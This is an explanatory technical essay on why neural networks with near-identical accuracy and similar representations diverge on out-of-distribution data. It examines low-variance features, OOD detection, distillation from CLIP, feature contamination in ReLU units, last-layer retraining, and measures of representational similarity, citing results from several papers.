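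Schoots and Cope (2023) tested this fairly directly in *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They trained 51 pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. The first network in each pair described a photograph in 64 to 512 bits, and the second used the description to pick out the photograph from a group of 3 to 20. They then removed up to a quarter of the bits, starting with those that had the lowest entropy, meaning that they were almost always 0 or almost always 1. These bits also have the lowest variance. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

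| Test images | Lowest-variance bits removed | Highest-variance bits removed | Random bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | +1.6 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| Handwritten digits | +9.4 | −16.6 | +4.2 |
| Plant leaves | +3.0 | −18.5 | +2.1 |
| Tissue samples | −2.0 | −7.8 | +3.4 |

On handwritten digits, removing the low-variance bits helped more than removing random ones. On plant leaves the difference was small, and on tissue samples removing random bits worked better. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 8 to 24 points when the low-variance bits were removed. Schoots and Cope could not explain why removing bits improved accuracy even on familiar photographs.

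The way the bits were removed also complicates the comparison. The researchers replaced each removed bit with 0.5, which is close to the average value of a high-variance bit. A low-variance bit is nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, so setting it to 0.5 also moves it away from its average. Replacing every bit with its own average would have been a cleaner test.

*Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) describes classifiers trained to tell AI-written from human text using the representations of three language models, then tested on text from other sources. Removing low-variance components didn't harm the classifiers or significantly improve them, while removing the quarter of components with the most variance did harm them. Yet some classifiers still did better than chance on a new domain using only the 10% of components with the least variance. The low-variance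 components therefore contained useful information, but it was apparently unnecessary when the higher-variance components were available.

Some networks also have the features they need after the data shifts in their larger components. *Freeze then Train* (2022) used photographs of birds on land or water (Waterbirds) and portraits of celebrities (CelebA). In both datasets, an irrelevant property usually matches the label, such as a water background for a waterbird. The researchers retrained the last layer on data from the new setting, then measured performance on the group of images with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same with the top 64 principal components (93.2% on the birds and 94.2% on the portraits) as with all the features (93.1% and 94.5%).

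Readouts can behave differently even when they use only a few components. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) trained readouts on just four components, which held about 99% of the variance in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer. Discarding training examples until the groups were balanced still improved accuracy on the hardest group. The low-variance components can't explain that improvement, because the readouts never received them.

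### Unfamiliar inputs can disturb the tail without changing the answer

Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs rely on low-variance directions. The squared Mahalanobis distance, for example, is the sum of the squared deviations along each principal component, each divided by that component's variance. A deviation of 1 adds 100 to the sum along a component with variance 0.01, and 0.01 along one with variance 100.

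In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested which components make the method work. They tried to detect photographs of house numbers using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Detection accuracy is the chance that the method rates a random house-number photograph as stranger than a random CIFAR-10 photograph. They also trained a linear classifier on the same components to label CIFAR-10 photographs.

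| Components used | Detection accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| First 9 | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Components 10 to 512 | 94.1% | 20.5% |

The smaller components were slightly better than the first nine at detecting unfamiliar images but almost useless for classifying objects, where guessing would score 10%. For a small component to affect behaviour on unfamiliar data, the data must change its activity and its readout weight must be large enough. House numbers clearly change the activity of the smaller components. The classification results suggest that most of these components don't need a large readout weight, but they could still have one, because the classifier was given only familiar photographs.

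Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, report a similar pattern in medical images. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct another network's activations. For images of breast cells from an unrelated medical application, the squared reconstruction errors grew more in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones, by a factor of 1.64 on average.

That difference is useful for detection but fairly small for a readout, because a factor of 1.64 in squared size is only about 1.28 in size. A direction with a hundredth of a dominant direction's variance would go from 10% of the dominant direction's size to about 13%, and would still need roughly eight times the dominant direction's weight to have a similar effect on the readout. Individual directions may grow much more than the average.

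Other shifts may act mainly on high-variance directions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) proposes that changes in the colour of image artefacts do this. Detectors that give those directions little weight could then miss quite obvious changes.

### Compressed classes and new tasks

Networks that compress each class into fewer dimensions tend to be less useful for recognising new classes. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* reports this for a range of image networks, and Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, test whether this compression can predict failures.

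Chou and colleagues trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, varying the training method, its settings and the random seed. All the networks scored between 88% and 95% on the test set. The researchers froze each network, trained a new linear readout on images of other classes and measured its accuracy. They then looked for properties of the CIFAR-10 representations that predicted this accuracy.

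Two of the best predictors of performance on new classes were effective dimension and effective utility, and networks with higher values of both tended to do better. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the images of one class spread out, with more weight on the images that matter most for separating the classes. Effective utility is low when a network squeezes the images of each class together more than necessary.

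The researchers also applied these measures to networks trained on ImageNet. For each of 20 designs, they compared two sets of published weights, the newer of which was more accurate on ImageNet. The two measures pointed to the same set for 14 designs, and in 13 of these it was the older one. Across nine new tasks, the set they pointed to performed better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The set with the higher ImageNet accuracy performed better in only 37% of comparisons across all 20 designs.

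Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* that training on high-resolution images with many classes greatly reduced compression.

These results fit the idea that small features left over from training can be useful later. A network can do its original task well without them, as the distilled bird classifiers did. But Chou and colleagues measured only how many dimensions a class occupies. They didn't identify which features lie in the low-variance dimensions, or remove or alter any directions. The networks also differed in more than their random seeds. Chou and colleagues trained a new readout for each task, so the experiment shows what information was available but doesn't test how the original readout would respond to unfamiliar images.

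A representation's measured dimension can also depend very little on its low-variance components. The participation ratio, a simpler measure that predicted transfer well, is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances. For components with variances of 10, 1 and 0.1, it is 1.22. Without the smallest component, it is 1.20. Differences in this measure therefore mostly reflect how variance is shared among the larger components.

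The link between compression and performance didn't hold for damaged versions of familiar photographs. Ordinary test accuracy best predicted performance on those, though not always reliably. It could hardly have predicted differences between D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, because their accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost identical.

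## What else could make similar models behave differently?

Two networks with similar internal representations could disagree on unfamiliar data for reasons other than tail features. They might have the same features but weight them differently in the readout, or rely on different large features. They might represent familiar images alike and unfamiliar ones differently. Training might also mix irrelevant background features into the units that detect the object.

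Swapping two networks' low-variance directions would help distinguish these explanations, because under most of the alternatives the networks would still disagree.

### Students that match a robust teacher

CLIP copes with sketches, cartoons and unusual photographs much better than networks trained only on ImageNet. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, tested whether a new network could acquire this robustness by copying CLIP's representations:

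1. They gave a student network the same design as CLIP's image network, but random starting weights.
2. They trained it on ImageNet photographs to reproduce CLIP's representation of each one, minimising the squared distance between the two.
3. They froze both networks and trained a linear readout for each on ImageNet's labels.
4. They tested both on ImageNet and on five shifted sets, including ObjectNet, sketches and a newly collected version of ImageNet.

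| Network design | ImageNet accuracy: teacher, student | Average accuracy on shifted sets: teacher, student |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4%, 69.9% | 39.4%, 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3%, 72.3% | 45.3%, 35.2% |
| ResNet-50, 4 times the computation | 76.2%, 76.3% | 51.5%, 41.4% |
| ResNet-50, 16 times the computation | 80.2%, 79.7% | 60.6%, 48.3% |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 79.4%, 73.6% | 57.6%, 37.1% |

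The four ResNet students matched their teachers almost exactly on ImageNet but scored 8 to 12 points lower after a shift. The transformer student was also worse on ImageNet, so a poorer fit probably explains part of its larger gap. On average, the students closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary ImageNet networks and CLIP.

How far students fell behind their teachers depended heavily on the kind of shift. The largest ResNet student was 1.6 points behind its teacher on newly collected photographs, but 15.6 points behind on sketches and 18.6 on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, a student matched its teacher on familiar hospitals (98.3% against 98.2%) but was 3 points behind on a new one. Students lost more on wildlife photographs and on another set of sketches, but there they were also clearly worse than their teachers on familiar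 data, so the models weren't equally accurate to begin with.

### How useful units pick up the background

Zhang and colleagues propose that networks learn background features even when those features are unrelated to the label. This happens because a ReLU unit outputs zero for some inputs, and training on those inputs doesn't change its incoming weights.

Suppose a unit raises the score for "cow", and the brightness of the background averages 0.5 for both cows and camels. Each cow photograph that activates the unit pushes its brightness weight up, and each camel photograph that activates it pushes the weight down. If the classes are equally common and contribute equally to the loss, the net push is proportional to

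½ × 0.5 × (share of cows that activate the unit − share of camels that activate it).

A linear unit has no off state, so it responds to every photograph and the pushes on its brightness weight cancel during training. If a ReLU unit responds to 90% of cows and 10% of camels, the net push is 0.2, and the weight grows even though brightness is unrelated to the animal. Zhang and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks accumulate background features in this way, while two-layer linear networks don't.

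For example, suppose s is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and b is the brightness, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training. A cow unit outputs s + b when that is positive and zero otherwise, and a camel unit does the same with −s + b. For a cow at average brightness (b = 0.5), the two units output 1.5 and 0. If a shift lowers b to −0.5, they output 0.5 and 0, which still identifies the cow, but less clearly. At b = −1, both units output 0 for cows and camels alike, so no readout can tell the animals apart.

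The theorem shows that the loss stays substantial when the background features change sign. Because this loss also penalises correct answers given with too little confidence, the theorem does not show that the network must get most labels wrong.

This mechanism leads to different predictions from the tail-feature account. In the example, the component that separates cows from camels accounts for about 97% of the variance in training, and the component that encodes only brightness accounts for the other 3%. Deleting the small component or swapping it with another network's wouldn't help at b = −1, because brightness has also reduced the difference between cows and camels along the large component.

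The theorem also holds for almost any random starting weights, so copies trained from different seeds should fail in much the same way. The theorem therefore explains a gap between a student and its teacher better than it explains the wide spread among BERT copies on HANS.

Experiments provide some evidence of this mechanism. Zhang and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to output the useful features themselves, and it still picked up background features, though a linear network didn't. When they added red borders to CIFAR-10 images at random, regardless of label, visualisations of a ResNet's learned features showed reddish areas. The units in their distilled networks also responded more unequally to different classes than those in random networks, and this inequality was smaller on shifted data. None of these results shows how much of the distilled networks' lost robustness comes from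 contamination.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that CLIP avoids the problem because varied training data leads it to represent background features along separate directions. A linear readout of CLIP's representations distinguished photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches with an error of 0.06% to 0.19%, compared with 1.02% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This difference fits the conjecture, but the ordinary network also separated the styles almost perfectly.

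A simpler explanation is that the student's training never included CLIP's responses to sketches. Many functions agree with CLIP on photographs but differ from it on sketches, just as haze and brightness could be identical in training and differ on the coast. Zhang and colleagues point out that CLIP stays robust even when its training data exclude images like those in the shifted test sets. But those data are still far more varied than the ImageNet photographs the student learned from.

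### Is the student's error in the tail?

Contamination and tail features could both be part of the explanation. *OPRD* (2026) splits a student's error by principal component in the same way as the mismatch D in stitching. With the best linear map from student to teacher, each component's contribution to the error is its variance times the fraction of that variance the student can't predict.

Suppose one component of the teacher's representation accounts for 90% of the variance and 100 others account for 0.1% each. A student whose error is 5% of the total variance could have missed 50 of the small components entirely, or it could have captured all of them and failed to predict an eighteenth of the large component's variance. The total error is the same in both cases, so a close average match to the teacher isn't enough to tell which features the student lacks.

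Measuring the student's errors in each component, on photographs and then on sketches, would help test the tail-feature explanation. If the errors on photographs were mostly in small components, and those components grew on sketches, tail features would explain why the difference went unnoticed on photographs. Contamination might still explain how the background got into the student's units. If the large components had errors only on sketches, tail features would be a poor explanation.

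The training target matters too. In *CLIP-RD* (2026), students trained on the relations between examples scored 1.1 to 2.0 points higher on shifted versions of ImageNet than students trained by an earlier method. This gain is small compared with the gaps in the table, although the networks and training methods differ.

### Good features with a poor readout

A network can contain the features it needs and still give them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing only the last layer of a trained network. They trained the new layer on a small set of examples in which an irrelevant cue no longer predicted the label. In the bird photographs, for example, waterbirds and landbirds appeared equally often on land and on water.

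| Task | Irrelevant cue | Accuracy on the hardest group: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6%, 70.1% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, because the new readouts made less use of a cue that usually works.

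The features were often present even when the original network seemed not to use them. One network learned from photographs in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. It got only 38.4% of the hardest group right on the normal test, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on birds without backgrounds got 95.5%. Both started from ImageNet weights, which probably helped.

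Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and an item of clothing in the bottom half. When the halves always matched in training, the network scored 0% on groups where they conflicted, but a new readout could still identify the clothing with high accuracy. When the bottom half was instead a more complex CIFAR-10 photograph that always matched the digit in training, a new readout was much less successful at identifying the photograph.

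The spread between runs is more directly relevant to networks with equal test scores. Before retraining, the bird networks' average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across runs, but their accuracy on the hardest group had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Retraining the readout reduced the spread on the hardest group to 0.2 points. For hair colour, that spread fell from 2.8 to 1.1 points. On the two language tasks, the runs differed little before retraining, and the spread rose slightly afterwards.

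This suggests that the bird networks had similarly useful features and differed mainly in how they used them. A new readout could also have learned to use tail features that the old one neglected. But in *Freeze then Train*, the top 64 principal components worked as well as all the features on the same bird photographs, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Is it the retraining or the data?

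Some earlier work found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data was as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the number of rare-group examples in each stage of training, from 5% of the number in the common groups to an equal number.

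Retraining gave significant gains only when the new data were better balanced than the old. In benchmarks that seemed to show otherwise, the researchers had often balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples on which the original network performed poorly.

Retraining has drawbacks, but the results support the idea that the network had already learned the features before retraining. A readout retrained on data with a given balance was about as accurate on the hardest group as a whole network trained at that balance, most clearly for toxic comments. The earlier layers had therefore learned nearly everything they needed from unbalanced data. On the sentence task, however, ordinary training did better than any version of retraining that Hill and colleagues tried.

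Retraining only the last layer helps much less on some other shifts. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on photographs repainted to remove their original texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a whole network trained on those images. When they retrained the last layer on a mix of ordinary and repainted photographs, accuracy on paintings and other renditions rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, almost as high as the 27.6% for a whole network trained on the mix. Accuracy on damaged images rose only from 39.8% to 40.7%, compared with 45.7% for the whole network.

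The readout may receive useful and irrelevant features mixed together in a way it can't separate. Many image networks average their activations over all positions in the image before the last layer, which combines a patch of grass and a patch containing a muzzle into one list of numbers. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) replaces this average with a trained weighting of the positions. It reports better robustness than retraining the last layer alone, and attributes the improvement to useful and irrelevant features being easier to separate before averaging.

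Information can also disappear before it reaches the last layer, and no readout can recover a feature that its input lacks. Harun and colleagues trained linear readouts at every layer of 64 networks, using images from other datasets. In 39 of the networks, the readout from the layer just before the output was less than 80% as accurate as the one from the best layer. These were new tasks, so the loss might be smaller when the images change but the original labels still apply.

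Researchers could test the readout explanation on two copies that disagree by training new last layers for both, using the same method and the same balanced data. If the copies then agreed on other shifted examples, their old last layers would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If they still disagreed, their representations would probably differ in some way.

### Different large features

Two networks might instead have different dominant shortcuts. The colour and shape networks that Smith and colleagues stitched together were an extreme case, and fine-tuned language models are a more natural one. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers by measuring the loss along a straight line from one model's weights to another's.

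The models formed groups. Loss stayed low along the line between two models in the same group, but rose a lot in the middle of the line between models from different groups. Although their test performance was similar, the groups had learned different general strategies. On sentences designed to expose shortcuts, one group behaved as if word order didn't matter, while another used rules based on sentence structure.

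A barrier can arise even between two networks that both have an error of 0 in training. Suppose the features x and y both equal the correct output in training, with a variance of 1. One network passes x through its first hidden unit, and the other passes y through its second. Every weight in use equals 1, so both networks give the correct output. Averaging the networks halves each of these weights, so the output becomes 0.25x + 0.25y. This is half the correct value, so the mean squared error is 0.25.

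A barrier doesn't prove that two networks use different features, though. If both carried x but through different hidden units, their average would have the same error of 0.25. There would also be no barrier if one network carried x and the other carried y through the same hidden unit, because the average would output (x + y)/2, which has no error in training. Mismatched units are less of a concern in models fine-tuned from shared weights, because their units start out aligned. The specially designed sentences are still the main evidence about what each group learned.

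Distinct strategies explain some results better than a large collection of tail features. If many small, independent differences decided the answers, we would expect the models' tendencies to vary continuously. A choice between two rules can produce separate groups, as in the question-forming models that mostly scored either 100% or 0%. But a single tail feature could also split models into two groups, so researchers need to know how much variance the deciding feature has. If it accounts for much of the variance, swapping the large components should transfer one model's behaviour to the other, while swapping the tail should have little effect.

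Separately trained networks can also contain useful features that a single network would miss. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses work by Zhang and Bottou, who compared one large network with an ensemble of narrower ones with the same total number of parameters. The two did about equally well on data from the training distribution. On a related task outside that distribution, linear readouts did substantially better with the ensemble's features. This is good evidence that separate training leads to more varied features, but it doesn't show whether the additional features are large or small.

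### Similarity on the wrong images

A high similarity score is an average, so it may hide differences on the images that matter. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score for individual images. For each network, the method takes the dot products between one image's representation and those of all the other images. The image's score is the cosine between the two networks' lists.

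They applied it to pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. CKA in the layer before the output is typically above 0.9 for such pairs, but an average of 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The mean score can be high even with that many low-scoring images. If 710 images scored 0.70 and the rest 0.98, the mean would still be 0.96.

The networks disagreed most often on images with low similarity scores, and usually at least one of them was wrong. Unfamiliar images were also more likely to have dissimilar representations. But ambiguous images could cause both low similarity and mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show which features are responsible.

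The other images in the comparison matter as well. Take the two weight models from earlier, one of which measures haze and the other brightness. Suppose a coastal photograph has a true weight of 1, a haze of 2 and a brightness of −2. The models output 3 and −1. Compared with the training photographs, where haze and brightness have a variance of 0.01, this photograph's similarity score is

1 / (1 + 2² × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

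Compared with other coastal photographs, where both have a variance of 4, it is 1 / (1 + 2² × 4), or about 0.06. So adding a few unfamiliar images to a familiar test set might not reveal the difference, even when researchers score each image separately.

It isn't clear how much comparisons between real networks change on unfamiliar data. Brown, Shapiro and colleagues report in *Wild Comparisons* that similarity scores change, but that the ranking of which models are more alike changes little for reasonable datasets. This suggests that comparisons on familiar data aren't completely misleading. However, scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 could fall to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 without changing the ranking, and the models might then behave very differently.

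Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that similarity on one dataset doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and that the training objective largely determines whether it does. The ranking may therefore change between datasets. But copies that differ only in their seeds share an objective, so their similarity may be more consistent than that of the varied models in the study.

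The images can also make networks look alike, because two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in almost any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects CKA for similarities already present in the inputs. The corrected score tracked accuracy on damaged images better than ordinary CKA for every type of damage, with the greatest benefit on images least like the originals. CKA may therefore miss some information on familiar data because similarities between the images hide it, not because it is in low-variance features.

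A fall in similarity after a shift in the data supports the tail-feature account only if the features that distinguish the networks varied little in training. Similarity could also fall because features that varied a lot but always occurred together in training stop occurring together.
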